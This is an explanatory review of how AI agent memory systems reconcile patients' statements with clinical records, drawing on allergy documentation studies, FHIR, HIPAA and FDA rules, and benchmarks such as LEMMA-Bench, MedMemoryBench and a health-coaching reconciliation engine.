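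Many patients doubt that they have the allergy on their record but have no safe way to find out. In *Management of penicillin allergy in primary care*, a 72-year-old woman recalled a mild rash in 1959 and told the interviewer that she had "never actually had the nerve" to say she wasn't allergic. If she later told a chatbot that she wasn't, she would be expressing a reasonable suspicion, but an agent that stored "User has no allergies" would record it as a fact.

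### Missing allergies and corrections that don't last

Records also omit some allergies. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, compared two systems in Madrid, one used by a large hospital and the other by primary care. Of 223 patients with a documented drug allergy, 94 had allergies listed only in the hospital system, 36 only in the primary care system and 88 in both. The remaining five had an allergy recorded only in free-text notes, which don't trigger automatic warnings. For 12 of the 88 patients with allergies listed in both systems, the two lists were entirely different.

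One patient in the study went into anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction, after staff gave them amoxicillin. The patient had reacted to it before, but the allergy wasn't in the electronic record, so no alert appeared. An agent could make the same mistake if a patient reported an allergy and the agent instead trusted a record that didn't list it.

In *Identifying and Reconciling Patients' Allergy Information Within the Electronic Health Record*, Vallamkonda, Ortega and colleagues looked for similar gaps in a large Boston hospital network. Of 718,315 patients with an active allergy entry, 37% had records that needed some reconciliation, often because details of the reaction were in a free-text comment. Other problems were more dangerous. The researchers reviewed 137 cases in which clinicians had stopped an order for an ACE inhibitor, the class of drugs that includes lisinopril,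 because of an allergic response. In 34% of these cases, nobody had added the drug to the allergy list. The researchers also found 16 patients who had a positive blood test for latex allergy but no latex entry.

Even after a test disproves an allergy, clinicians may add it back to the patient's record. Of 737 patients in Boston with an order for a penicillin challenge test, 55 had the allergy removed from their record and later added back. The researchers judged that 36 of these additions were wrong. The record system stored test results as free text and didn't alert clinicians when they re-entered an allergy that a test had ruled out. In the wrong additions, a clinician's newest entry overrode better evidence, much as a user's newest statement can in an agent's memory.

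The other 19 additions were justified, because 16 patients had delayed reactions to the test and three reacted to a later dose. Staff in *PEN-DEL*, a 2026 hospital project that removed penicillin labels from 24 older patients, handled one such reaction well. When a patient developed an itchy rash on the eighth day, they told the patient's family doctor and pharmacy and restored the allergy entry, this time with a description of the reaction. A later clinician could then see what had happened, which the original label might not have made clear.

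### How clinicians reconcile two accounts

Clinicians check medication records through an established procedure called medication reconciliation. As García González and colleagues describe it, a clinician first compiles the best possible medication history, ideally by interviewing the patient and consulting at least one other source. The clinician then compares it with the current orders and asks the prescriber about each difference. Some differences are deliberate, such as when a hospital pauses a drug before surgery, and the prescriber corrects the rest. Finally, the clinician documents the changes and passes them on to the patient and whoever takes over their care.

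For lisinopril, this would mean asking the user whether they take it, seeing that the prescription is still active, and telling the doctor about the cough. Neither account automatically replaces the other. The doctor learns about the conflict and decides whether to cancel the prescription.

Reconciliation matters most when patients move between home, hospital wards and other care. *Unintentional medication discrepancies at care transitions* found such discrepancies in 64% of a group of critically ill older adults. They were most common at discharge, and omitted drugs made up 96% of the total.

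Medication reconciliation takes time and doesn't always produce an accurate list. In *The impact of clinical pharmacists’ medication reconciliation upon patients’ admission*, doctors produced an accurate drug history for 50% of patients and pharmacists for 75%. Pugh and colleagues add that clinicians usually reconcile medicines only at particular moments, such as hospital admission, and can miss changes that build up over weeks or months. A coaching agent may talk to the patient every few days, so it is well placed to detect these changes. Pugh and colleagues' system tries to automate part of the reconciliation.

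### Separate places for separate facts

Hospitals and software companies often exchange clinical data in a standard format called FHIR, which has separate record types for orders and patients' reports. A MedicationRequest is an order for a drug. According to HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, a MedicationStatement can record what a patient reports taking, not taking, having taken in the past or planning to take. The prescription for lisinopril would go in a MedicationRequest and "I've stopped taking it" in a MedicationStatement, so neither needs to overwrite the other.

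A prescription and a patient's use of the drug are easy to confuse, partly because patients can report prescriptions too, as in "another doctor prescribed me lisinopril". HL7 explains in a note on the standard that a MedicationRequest can hold this kind of report but can't express "I am taking this medication". FHIR Chat's *MedicationStatement.notTaken* (2018) discusses patients who don't take a drug that their prescriber thinks they should. One participant argued that a single status field shouldn't mix codes about the order with codes about the drug's use. A memory entry such as "Lisinopril: inactive" has this problem because it could mean that the doctor cancelled the prescription or that the patient stopped taking the drug.

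For allergies, FHIR has a field for how certain the entry is. HL7 calls an allergy "unconfirmed" if nobody has objectively verified it, "presumed" if the available clinical information makes it highly likely, and "confirmed" after objective verification, such as a test. It is "refuted" only if someone has disputed or disproved it with "a sufficient level of clinical certainty". "Entered in error" is for mistakes, such as putting a sister's allergy in the patient's record. A separate field can mark an allergy as resolved, meaning that the patient no longer has it.

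These fields distinguish an allergy that faded from one that never existed. The childhood hives would normally support an unconfirmed entry. A casual "no allergies" wouldn't be certain enough to refute that entry, but a negative challenge test could refute it.

FHIR provides fields for this information, but clinicians still have to fill them in correctly. The Boston record system shows the consequences of recording a test result in free text instead. The standard also does not govern a consumer chatbot's private memory, so the chatbot's developer can store "no allergies" as a plain sentence with no status.

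### What the law requires

In the United States, the privacy regulations under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, give patients the right to ask for corrections to their health records (45 CFR 164.526). The rule covers health plans, clearinghouses that process health claims, and care providers that send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. They normally have 60 days to act on a request and may extend that once by 30 days.

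A provider can refuse a patient's request to amend a record if the existing entry is accurate and complete, or in most cases if another organisation created it. If the provider agrees, it must at least identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform people who may have relied on the old information to the patient's detriment. The rule doesn't require the provider to erase the original entry.

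If the provider refuses to change the entry, the patient can submit a written statement of disagreement. The provider may write a rebuttal. It must attach or link these documents to the disputed entry and include them, or an accurate summary, when it later discloses that entry. A future doctor can then see both the allergy and the patient's reasons for disputing it. An agent could similarly keep a disputed memory and attach the user's objection to it.

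HIPAA's right to amendment generally doesn't apply to a consumer chatbot. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant directly to the public isn't a health plan or care provider just because users tell the assistant about their allergies. The right can apply if a hospital offers the assistant to its patients and a technology company runs it on the hospital's behalf. If the hospital uses the assistant's memory to make decisions about patients, that memory can become part of the records covered by the right, and the hospital's contract must require the company to help with amendments.

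The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a stricter but narrower rule about preserving old entries. It covers electronic records that FDA regulations require, such as those that drug manufacturers keep about production and clinical trials. Under 21 CFR 11.10(e), systems that hold these records must keep a secure, time-stamped log of when people create, change or delete them. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and organisations must keep the log at least as long as the record.

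This rule also doesn't cover a chatbot that remembers a user's allergies for everyday advice. If a drug company used an agent to collect symptoms from trial participants, the rule could apply to those records, and replacing "rash on day 3" with "no rash" without keeping the original entry would then break it. Letta's file history and Zep's dated facts already preserve earlier entries, but neither feature alone would meet the FDA's other requirements. The developer of a consumer assistant can keep such a history, but neither rule requires it.

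## How well memory systems track clinical facts

An agent that keeps every earlier entry can't lose the record of a penicillin allergy, but it has more old facts to mistake for current ones. This risk grows as a patient's history gets longer. When researchers tested memory systems on long medical histories, many of the wrong answers came from outdated facts.

### LEMMA-Bench

In *MedCache*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called LEMMA-Bench from the de-identified hospital records of 91 patients. The patients had 1,152 hospital admissions in total, with at least eight each. The average record covers nearly six years and holds 2,125 laboratory results from 88 different tests, or about 24 results per test.

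The researchers drafted 474 multiple-choice questions and kept 188 after an automated filter and two rounds of expert checks. Of these, 82 require a single fact, such as the latest result of a blood test. Another 46 require combining several results recorded over time, and 60 require combining evidence from different specialties, such as kidney and heart medicine. Each question has a cutoff date, and a system may use only what the record contained by then.

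Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B answered the questions for every system. The table shows the three memory systems discussed earlier, the full record, and ClinicalAgents, the best of the eight existing methods.

| System | What the model received | All questions correct | Single facts | Over time | Across specialties | Share of errors due to outdated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 version | Up to 20 entries, chosen for relevance and recency | 38% | 42% | 36% | 35% | 60% |
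| MemGPT version | The most recent entries and one summary of everything earlier | 61% | 73% | 75% | 35% | 41% |
| Full record | Everything, in chronological order | 71% | 74% | 67% | 71% | 55% |
| Zep version | The 20 entries that best matched the question's keywords | 73% | 89% | 87% | 41% | 72% |
| ClinicalAgents | The shared record, once to propose an answer and again to check it | 92% | 94% | 98% | 83% | 57% |

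Chan and colleagues wrote simplified versions of the memory policies in Mem0, MemGPT and Zep instead of running the real systems, so these scores are weak evidence of how the products perform. As they describe it, their Zep version lacks the end dates that the real Zep uses to retire old facts. Their Mem0 version only adds facts, as the company's 2026 release does. Neither version deletes a fact when a newer one contradicts it, so the test can't show how much harm overwriting would do. It does show what can go wrong when a system keeps old facts without working out which ones still hold.

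Chan and colleagues sorted the errors into outdated evidence, missed evidence and fabrication. Outdated evidence was the largest class for seven of the eight existing methods. The exception was the MemGPT version, which more often missed the evidence, perhaps because it condenses a patient's whole earlier history into one summary.

The last column gives the share of each system's errors that came from outdated evidence, so a system that made few errors can still have a high figure. Multiplying this share by the system's error rate gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, outdated evidence made about 37% of all answers wrong with the Mem0 version, 19% with the Zep version, 16% with the full record and 5% with ClinicalAgents.

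### The wrong clotting time

One question asked for a patient's latest partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds. The model answered 102.8 seconds, a result from earlier in the same hospital stay, whether it was given the full record, the Mem0 version or the Zep version.

A clotting time of 102.8 seconds usually means the blood is clotting far too slowly, often because the patient is getting a lot of heparin, a blood thinner. An agent that mistook this old value for the current one could recommend cutting the dose for a patient whose clotting time had already come down.

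Preferring the newest result would have given the right answer here, because the question asks for the latest measurement and nobody disputes either one. But deleting the older result would hide the fall from 102.8 to 38.6 seconds, which matters when choosing the next dose.

The model made this mistake even with the full record in chronological order. In StaleBench, dates were enough for models to pick the current version nearly every time, but they had only five short entries to read. In LEMMA-Bench, the full record averaged about 30,000 tokens per question.

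### Recording when a fact is valid

Chan and colleagues' own system, MedCache, stores each clinical fact with its value, source and validity interval, the period when the fact applies. Like the real Zep, it also records when an event happened separately from when the information became available. If a nurse takes a blood sample at 6 a.m. and the laboratory reports the result at 8, an agent reconstructing what doctors knew at 7 shouldn't use that result.

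When asked a question, MedCache passes on only the facts that were valid at that moment. For tests where the trend matters, it also keeps a limited series of earlier results. It files each fact under one or more medical specialties, so that a potassium result is available to both the kidney and the heart specialist. A small trained classifier chooses which specialties' memories to search. For most questions, a single model then answers. If the question needs the judgement of several specialties, several copies of the model each assess the case, and another call combines their assessments.

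MedCache answered 93.6% of the questions correctly and ClinicalAgents 91.5%, a difference of only four questions. But MedCache used about 8,700 tokens per question, compared with 31,500 for ClinicalAgents.

The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time. Without the validity intervals, overall accuracy fell from 92% to 84%. Nearly all of the drop came from questions about single facts and changes over time, on which accuracy fell from 93.5% to 71.7%. Removing only the classifier that chooses which memories to search lowered overall accuracy further, to 77%. An agent evidently has to find the right group of facts before it can benefit from knowing which are current.

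In another test, Chan and colleagues added up to 20 outdated laboratory values and 100 facts from unrelated specialties to each record, after checking that none of the outdated values changed the correct answer. MedCache's accuracy stayed at 71%. Accuracy fell from 54% to 21% with ordinary retrieval and from 42% to 33% with the full record.

MedCache did much worse on two existing benchmarks of clinical notes. It answered 63% of the questions correctly on EHRNoteQA and 44% on LongHealth, while a model that read all of the patient's notes got 76% and 82.5%. Selecting facts by validity and specialty can evidently leave out details that a model would find by reading all the notes, at least when they are short enough to allow that.

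### How STAM moves a fact into history

MedCache works out the patient's current state when someone asks a question. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* introduces STAM, a system that decides what is current as each new entry arrives. It keeps the current state in a store called ACTIVE and everything that has ended or been replaced in another called HISTORY.

If a new note records that a patient has stopped lisinopril because of a cough, a small language model first splits the note into single assertions, such as "stopped lisinopril" and "had a cough on lisinopril". STAM then links each assertion to related memories in the ACTIVE store and gives each link a type, such as "treatment for", "monitoring for" or "drug interaction".

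Next, the system looks for older memories that the new assertions might affect. It searches by similarity, which should find "takes lisinopril 10 mg daily". It also follows the links, which might lead to a plan to check the patient's potassium while they take the drug. That plan may no longer apply, but a similarity search could easily miss it because the plan's wording has little in common with a remark about a cough.

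The language model then checks whether each of these older memories still describes the patient. If one doesn't, the system moves it to HISTORY, records the reason and links it to the newer memory, if there is one. The order in which entries arrive doesn't determine which are current. A newly prescribed drug may add to the existing treatment instead of replacing it, and a note that mentions a medicine the patient took years ago can go straight into HISTORY.

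For each question, STAM searches both stores, ACTIVE and HISTORY. A separate component then determines whether the answering model receives memories from both or only from ACTIVE. "Which medicines do I take?" would normally need only current memories, while "Which blood pressure drugs have I already tried?" would also need those from HISTORY.

### Detecting that one fact has replaced another

The researchers measured STAM's decisions on MedMemoryBench, a set of long medical dialogues that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) created with language models. The dialogues follow 20 invented patients with chronic diseases over a year, with about 100 conversations per patient. Thirteen medical professionals checked the illness histories, dialogues and answers.

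One study compared STAM with fixed rules for deciding what a newer entry replaces. The broader rule treats every kind of fact except one-off events as replaceable, so of the methods tested it is the closest to always overwriting older facts with the newest statement.

| Method | Real replacements detected | False archiving |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, measurements and doses only | 16.4% | 8.6% |
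| Fixed rule, everything except one-off events | 28.6% | 17.6% |
| STAM, searching by similarity only | 51.6% | 12.3% |
| STAM, with links as well | 53.9% | 7.6% |

False archiving means moving a memory to HISTORY although it still applies. The broad rule missed most of the real replacements and falsely archived memories more than twice as often as STAM. Judging each case by its content was clearly better, and the links mainly helped prevent false archiving.

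Even so, STAM missed 46% of the replacements. Each miss leaves an outdated fact in the ACTIVE store, where an agent may present it as current. A wrongly archived fact is still in HISTORY, but it won't influence an answer if the system classifies the question as needing only current facts.

### Where the full record still wins

The researchers also compared STAM with giving GPT-5 as much of the patient's record as the model could accept. They used four sets of questions. Scores for MedMemoryBench and ClinicalBench are percentages of correct answers, while scores for the other two measure how closely the wording matched the reference answer.

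| Test | Full record | STAM | Change in STAM's score without HISTORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMemoryBench (invented patients) | 63.2 | 52.9 | −5.0 |
| MedLoCoMo (invented dialogues based on hospital records) | 42.5 | 36.9 | +1.6 |
| ClinicalBench (hospital notes) | 51.8 | 49.0 | +0.5 |
| MIMIC-QA (structured hospital data) | 85.6 | 87.2 | −31.7 |

The full record did better than STAM on three of the four tests, and STAM's small lead on the fourth could be due to chance. On MedMemoryBench, the full record did better even though it was too long for GPT-5 in two thirds of cases and the researchers had to cut its oldest entries. On the questions closest to its purpose, such as those about a patient's latest state, STAM led by only one or two out of 50. With a much smaller answering model, Qwen3-4B, STAM did better than the full record on two tests and slightly worse on the other two.

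STAM's main problem on MedMemoryBench was that it selected too few of the useful facts it had stored. When GPT-5 received all of the stored memories instead of a selection, its score rose to 63.8, about the same as with the full record.

The last column, from a separate run, suggests what a system loses if it keeps only current facts. Many MIMIC-QA questions ask for the first, lowest or highest value during a hospital stay, which a system couldn't answer if it replaced each value with the next. On the other two hospital-based tests, leaving out HISTORY made almost no difference or helped slightly.

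For answering questions, keeping old facts mattered more than labelling them as past. With Qwen3-4B answering, STAM, which sorts facts into current and past, scored only 0.8 to 3.2 points higher than a version that kept adding memories and never moved any to HISTORY.

The researchers also tested whether a system could safely delete archived memories. They had a language model label which kinds of memory a system should never forget, then tried a simple rule that deleted archived memories, except diagnoses, that the system had marked as neither ongoing nor part of the patient's history. The rule removed 264 of the 617 memories labeled "never forget". A much stricter filter removed only 2.3% of the store, mostly trivia such as a humidifier setting, and lost 0.3% of the memories with that label. No clinician checked the labels, but the experiment illustrates why an outdated fact may still be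 useful. For example, an old walking-distance test may be the only baseline for judging whether a patient has got worse.

### Allergies, relatives and a painkiller

MedMemoryBench also tests whether an agent remembers facts that limit what it can safely recommend. Wang and colleagues gave each invented patient such facts early on, including allergies and drugs to avoid, and much later asked questions that depended on them. They examined these questions most closely for Letta, which had the best overall score of the memory systems they tested. Letta answered 60 of 87 safety-critical questions correctly (69%), including 8 of the 12 about drugs the patient must not take.

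The researchers then added about 200 unrelated conversations per patient. Some were general health questions, and in others the patient asked on behalf of a relative. On questions about the patient's latest state, accuracy fell from 69% to 52% for Letta and from 77% to 66% for a model reading the raw conversations, but rose from 54% to 60% for Mem0.

To find out why memory systems lead to wrong answers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGraph*, took 30 wrong answers from each of five systems on MedMemoryBench with the added conversations and inspected what the answering model had received. In 108 of the 150 cases, the model had received health information about someone else, such as the medicines of the patient's father. In 24 cases, it had only an outdated state or could not determine which state was current. In 18 cases, a necessary safety fact was missing.

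This seems to conflict with LEMMA-Bench, where outdated evidence was the main problem, but the histories are different. A hospital record covers one patient, while a person talking to an assistant also asks about their parents and children. Zhang and colleagues also counted whatever was present in the evidence, whether or not it caused the error, so a stray fact about the user's father may often have been harmless.

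One case shows how keeping both statements can fail. A patient with knee pain asked whether they could take a painkiller again. Their doctor had told them to stop ibuprofen, which could damage their kidneys when taken with two of their other drugs. LightMem retrieved both the patient's earlier use of ibuprofen and the instruction to stop, but didn't mark which was current. The model replied that a single 200 mg dose would be acceptable if the pain was very bad. MemOS had stored the instruction and the warning about the other drugs but retrieved neither.

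Zhang and colleagues' system, MedGraph, handles facts according to their type. It links successive entries about a medicine or diagnosis into a chain and treats the last one as current. It keeps every laboratory result and chooses the latest by date. It also records whom each fact is about and searches only those about the patient. Allergies, drug interactions and past operations go into a profile that the answering model receives with every question.

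| System | Questions about the latest state | Questions about when something happened | Needed safety fact missing from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 63% | 36% | 52% |
| MemOS | 61% | 50% | 60% |
| LightMem | 53% | 45% | 74% |
| MedGraph | 61% | 68% | 1% |

A version of Mem0 that updates and deletes memories did best at identifying the latest state but poorly at identifying when something had happened. This pattern would be expected from a system that discards earlier facts, but weak retrieval could also explain it.

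MedGraph's profile almost eliminated missing safety facts, but a model can still give the wrong advice when it has the relevant safety fact. MedGraph answered only 60% of the safety-related questions correctly with the profile, compared with 56% without it.

MedGraph also never removes anything from the list of safety facts. If the user with the childhood hives said "no allergies" while planning a trip, the penicillin entry would stay in the profile. But it would also stay after an allergist had ruled the allergy out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters because many penicillin allergy labels turn out to be wrong.

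### Patients who never misremember

In all of these tests, the later fact reliably shows what is true now. LEMMA-Bench uses laboratory results, prescriptions and notes from hospital records, so it contains no conversations in which patients misreport their own condition to an agent. Hospital records contain errors too, but the questions are written as if the records were correct. In MedMemoryBench, a language model plays a patient whose illness follows a prepared course. The patient reports changes in their condition, but the design includes no cases where the patient forgets an allergy and denies having it.

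A system could therefore score perfectly on both benchmarks and still accept every mistaken remark as true. STAM's update step checks whether a new entry means that an older one no longer applies, but doesn't separately check whether the new entry is true. A mistaken remark of "no allergies" could move the penicillin entry to HISTORY, with a reason and a link both based on that remark. MedCache's validity intervals have the same limitation as Zep's end dates.

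### A care agent that edits its own memories

Real patients do misremember, and at least one company has used a memory system with patients that overwrites facts. Hippocratic AI runs an agent that phones people with chronic conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. In *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,415 of the agent's calls with 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72.

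After each call, a language model compares the conversation with what the agent has stored about the patient. It first updates memories where needed by combining the old and new information into one entry that overwrites the previous one. It then looks for memories that are outdated or that the patient has directly contradicted, and the system deletes them. Finally, it adds new memories and filters out sensitive material such as passwords. The agent makes all these changes by itself, and the process Sanz Ausin and colleagues describe includes no check against the patient's clinical record.

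The memories cover medical history as well as hobbies and family. A patient might mention a penicillin allergy on one call and say "no allergies" on the next. The deletion step would be working as intended if it removed the first statement. The database keeps versions of the memories, so staff might be able to recover the old entry, but on later calls the agent uses the memories that remain.

The study measured how long patients stayed on the phone and how satisfied they were. Each memory the agent used was associated with about two and a half more minutes of conversation, though longer calls also give an agent more chances to bring up a memory. The researchers found no link with satisfaction, but the agent used memories in only 250 calls, so they could easily have missed one. Most patients had just one call during the study, so there were few chances for anyone to contradict an earlier statement.

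Hippocratic AI funded the study, and most of the researchers work there. They couldn't assess whether the memories used in the calls were accurate, and they didn't report how many memories the agent had deleted or whether any of those had been accurate.

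## Checking a patient's statement against the clinical record

Hippocratic AI's agent changes its memories of a patient without checking the clinical record. Pugh and colleagues designed a memory system for health coaching agents that does check it. Whenever something the patient says changes a memory, the system compares the new version with the record and reports any conflict. It doesn't decide which is right, and it can't edit the record.

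### Two stores and a check between them

What the patient says goes into one store, the narrative stream. A second store, the clinical stream, holds the patient's medical record in FHIR format, which the system can read but not change. After each message from the patient, a language model lists the changes to make in the narrative stream:

ΔM_N^(t) = f_ext(u_t, M_N^(t−1)).

Here u_t is the patient's message at turn t, M_N^(t−1) is the set of memories before that message, f_ext is the extraction step, and ΔM_N^(t) is the list of changes. An insert adds a memory, an update replaces the text of an existing memory, and a delete removes a memory.

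A second call to a language model, which Pugh and colleagues call the reconciliation engine (f_rec), compares each changed memory m_i with the clinical record M_C:

R_i = f_rec(m_i, M_C) = (d, E_c, s, σ, ψ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | 1 if there is a clinically relevant discrepancy, 0 if there isn't |
| E_c | The entries in the record that the discrepancy concerns |
| s | Its severity: low, medium or high |
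| σ | 1 if it puts the patient at immediate risk, 0 if it doesn't |
| ψ | The model's explanation in words |

Severity and urgency are separate because a moderate discrepancy can still need attention today. Pugh and colleagues give the example of a patient who takes half the prescribed dose of a drug.

Each entry in the record has three parts, e_j = (v_j, λ_j, ρ_j). For a prescription, v_j might be lisinopril 10 mg, λ_j the entry type (a medication order) and ρ_j its dates. The engine receives a summary of 1,100 to 1,600 tokens that covers conditions, medicines, allergies, procedures and the latest test results. Every item in the summary has a standard medical code, so the engine can cite the exact entry that a patient's remark conflicts with.

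The engine puts each memory into one of four classes. An agreement matches the record. A contradiction conflicts with it, as when a patient denies a documented allergy. A gap is something medically important that the record lacks, such as a supplement or a condition the patient considers cured. Everything else, such as a step goal, has no clinical relevance. Contradictions and gaps count as discrepancies.

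Pugh and colleagues want the engine to keep relying on allergy entries however old they are, but the only statement about age in their published prompt is that older records may be stale. The model therefore has to use its own medical knowledge to make an exception for allergies.

### Real coaching, invented records

To test the system, Pugh and colleagues needed long conversations in which patients sometimes contradict their records. They started with real text messages that researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago had collected between 26 patients and their human health coaches, and divided them into 432 sessions. The patients mostly discussed walking, motivation and what got in the way of their goals. The dataset did not include medical records.

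The researchers therefore gave each patient an artificial record. They generated 50 to 100 candidates per patient with Synthea, a program that simulates medical histories, and kept the one that best fitted the conversations. The chosen records listed an average of 26 conditions and seven medicines.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then read the records and wrote 243 scenarios in which a patient says something that their record contradicts or doesn't mention. It labelled 83 of them safety-critical. The model turned each scenario into a coaching conversation in which the patient mentions the medical detail while talking about exercise. The researchers inserted these synthetic sessions among the 432 real ones in date order.

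They ran the check on the 243 scenarios with two sets of memories. The first was an ideal reference set that a model had written from the transcripts. Two practitioners with clinical backgrounds reviewed 104 of these memories and found none of them inaccurate. The second set was whatever the system's own extraction step had stored. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did both the extraction and the checking.

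| | With ideal memories | With the system's own memories |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy detected | 84.4% | 70.8% |
| Discrepancy detected and a correct record entry cited | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| Safety-critical discrepancy detected | 86.7% | 75.9% |
| Severity the same as the label | 28.0% | 25.5% |

The first row is slightly generous because it counts any flag raised in the session. With ideal memories, 19 flags cited none of the expected entries, but the researchers reviewed them and found that all 19 were about the right problem.

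The full pipeline missed 20 of the 83 safety-critical discrepancies. Pugh and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to extraction, which is clearly right for ten of the 20, since the engine caught them when it received ideal memories. It missed the other ten even with ideal memories, so better extraction alone would have fixed at most half of the misses.

Only six of the test's 243 scenarios involve an allergy entry. The engine detected all six with ideal memories and four with the system's own. Six scenarios are far too few to estimate how often such a system would catch a false "no allergies" statement. The result for medication orders is more solid because it covers 92 scenarios. Detection there fell from 89% with ideal memories to 77% with the system's own.

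### The lisinopril that the system caught

In one scenario, a patient tells the coach that they stopped taking lisinopril a few days ago "because I think it was making me dizzy." The extraction step stores this as "stopped taking lisinopril a few days ago due to dizziness", with the date the patient reported it. The clinical record lists an active prescription for lisinopril 10 mg. The engine reports a high-severity contradiction and cites the prescription.

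In the notation above, d is 1, E_c contains the lisinopril order and s is high. Overwriting would also have stored what the patient actually takes, but the check shows that the doctor's order is still active, so somebody can find out whether the doctor knows.

The label "contradiction" is misleading here because the patient and the record can both be right. A program that treats the label as meaning one of them must be wrong could cancel the prescription or reject the patient's statement.

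Even in this successful case, the stored memory presents the drug as the cause of the dizziness, when the patient only suspected it was. If the dizziness has another cause, a doctor who reads the memory may stop a useful drug without looking for that cause.

### The peanut allergy that it missed

Another patient is considering peanut butter protein bars as a snack for walks. The patient says they should be fine because "I'm not allergic to anything major," but the record lists an active peanut allergy.

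The plan to eat peanuts and the denial of the allergy in that message should each have raised a flag. But the extraction step stored only that the patient was considering "a snack, like a protein bar," during walks to keep their energy up. The engine compared this note with the record, found nothing medical in the note and classified it as a routine snack preference.

Given what it received, the engine was right. A patient with the same allergy who planned to eat an oat bar could have produced exactly the same memory, and there would have been nothing to flag. If u is the message about peanut butter, u′ the message about oats and M the existing memories, then

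f_ext(u, M) = f_ext(u′, M) = m,

and the engine computes f_rec(m, M_C) in both cases. No improvement to f_rec can separate two messages that reach it as one memory. If the extraction step decides that a message contains nothing worth storing, the engine doesn't run at all.

The extraction instructions make this kind of loss likely. They come from a coaching application, and their examples are step goals, exercise equipment and work schedules. They list symptoms, conditions, over-the-counter medicines and supplements as information to extract, but not allergies. Of the information it should have stored across all sessions, the system captured 71% at least in part but only 26% in full. It captured less as conversations grew longer, whereas the engine's detection rate didn't change with length.

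### Deciding what to keep before knowing what will matter

*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar loss in assistants that run on a phone. Such an assistant keeps the model's intermediate calculations for everything the user has said, rather than written notes, so it doesn't have to process the text again. These calculations soon fill the phone's memory, and the software has to discard most of them.

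The researchers wrote 100 conversations, each 30 rounds long, in which a user asks for reminders and shopping lists and mentions in passing two personal facts, such as a drug allergy, a medicine or an emergency contact. When the software kept its whole memory, the model recalled these facts 97% of the time. When the software kept only a fifth of its memory, the model recalled them 0% to 1% of the time with each of the five methods tested for choosing what to keep. The best method had to keep 60% of the memory to reach 80% recall.

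The same methods score much higher in the usual tests, because the software there gets the question before it chooses what to keep. In such tests, two of the five methods recalled the facts 83% and 87% of the time. A phone assistant can't work that way, because it has to choose what to keep on Monday, before the user asks about antibiotics on Friday.

Pugh and colleagues' system is in a better position because it already has the record when the patient mentions the peanut butter bar, so it could identify anything about peanuts as important for this patient. But the record isn't an input to f_ext. An obvious remedy is to give the extraction step the patient's allergies and medicines and instruct it to keep every remark related to them. The model might then start writing facts from the record into the patient's narrative, which would blur the separation between the two stores. Nobody has tested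 this remedy on these conversations.

Another remedy is to keep the patient's exact words. MedGraph, the graph memory built by Zhang and colleagues, stores the original dialogue beside the facts it extracts and gives the answering model excerpts from both. The researchers also examined wrong answers from five other memory systems. In about two thirds of cases, the system had never stored the needed fact, or had stored it incompletely, in a form that was hard to find, or without noting whom it was about.

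Extraction is still worth doing. GPT-5.1 answered 33% of Zhang and colleagues' questions correctly with simple keyword search over whole conversations, and 44% with the same search over MedGraph's extracted facts. The complete system, which also uses the dialogue, reached 52%. MedGraph doesn't compare the facts or the dialogue with a clinical record, but a system that kept the full peanut message could at least check it against one later.

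In Zhu and colleagues' test, an assistant that had lost a fact nearly always asked the user for it again instead of inventing one, which is a fairly safe way to fail. The peanut case is worse because nothing in a tidy memory about protein bars would prompt anyone to ask.

### The narrative store still overwrites

Pugh and colleagues criticise general-purpose systems for overwriting older facts with the user's latest statement, but their own narrative stream does this too. An update replaces the text of an existing memory, and a delete removes the memory. The instructions limit this loss for facts that change, such as a step goal, by having the model include a short history of earlier values. Facts that should last, such as owning a treadmill, get their own entries so that an update to something else doesn't erase them.

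This is safe when the clinical record holds the important fact, because the patient's remarks can't change the record. But records often omit allergies, which leaves those facts unprotected. Suppose the user with the childhood hives mentions the penicillin allergy in March, and the record doesn't list one. The engine should flag the gap. If nobody acts on the flag and the user says "no allergies" in June, the extraction step may update or delete the March memory. The engine then compares the new statement with the record, which also shows no allergy, and reports no conflict.

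The engine compares a patient's statement with the clinical record but not with the patient's earlier statements. Adding the second comparison would be simple if the system kept the old memory. It is also unclear how the engine would check a deletion, which consists of a memory's identifier and a reason for removing it.

A system can store a patient's denial and still overlook it, as one sample output shows. A patient with a recurring sinus problem expects a prescription for amoxicillin and says they have no allergies. The engine flags a medium-severity gap because the record shows neither the current flare-up nor the new prescription. Its explanation doesn't mention the denial. That omission may be fine if the patient's record contains no allergy, but amoxicillin is a penicillin-type antibiotic, so a careful clinician would want to confirm the denial.

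### How far the results support the design

Pugh and colleagues conclude that checking patients' statements against clinical records is "both feasible and necessary" for health agents that work with patients over long periods. Their results support the claim that it is feasible, at least in simulation. But they didn't run Mem0, Zep or any other general-purpose memory system on the same conversations, so the study can't show how many errors the check would have prevented. Researchers could measure this by giving each system the 243 scenarios, asking it questions such as "Can I eat this?" and counting the dangerous answers.

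The study also lacks a simpler comparison, in which a model receives the raw session and the record together and lists any conflicts, without extracting memories first. In the peanut scenario, that model would have seen the words "peanut butter". If it did as well as the full system, the reasons to check stored memories would be cost and convenience rather than accuracy.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) paired 2,257 health questions with real, de-identified records and had Gemini 3.0 Flash answer them. Clinicians reviewed 95 of the questions and rated the answers considerably more helpful when the model had the record. The average rating rose from 0.13 to about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

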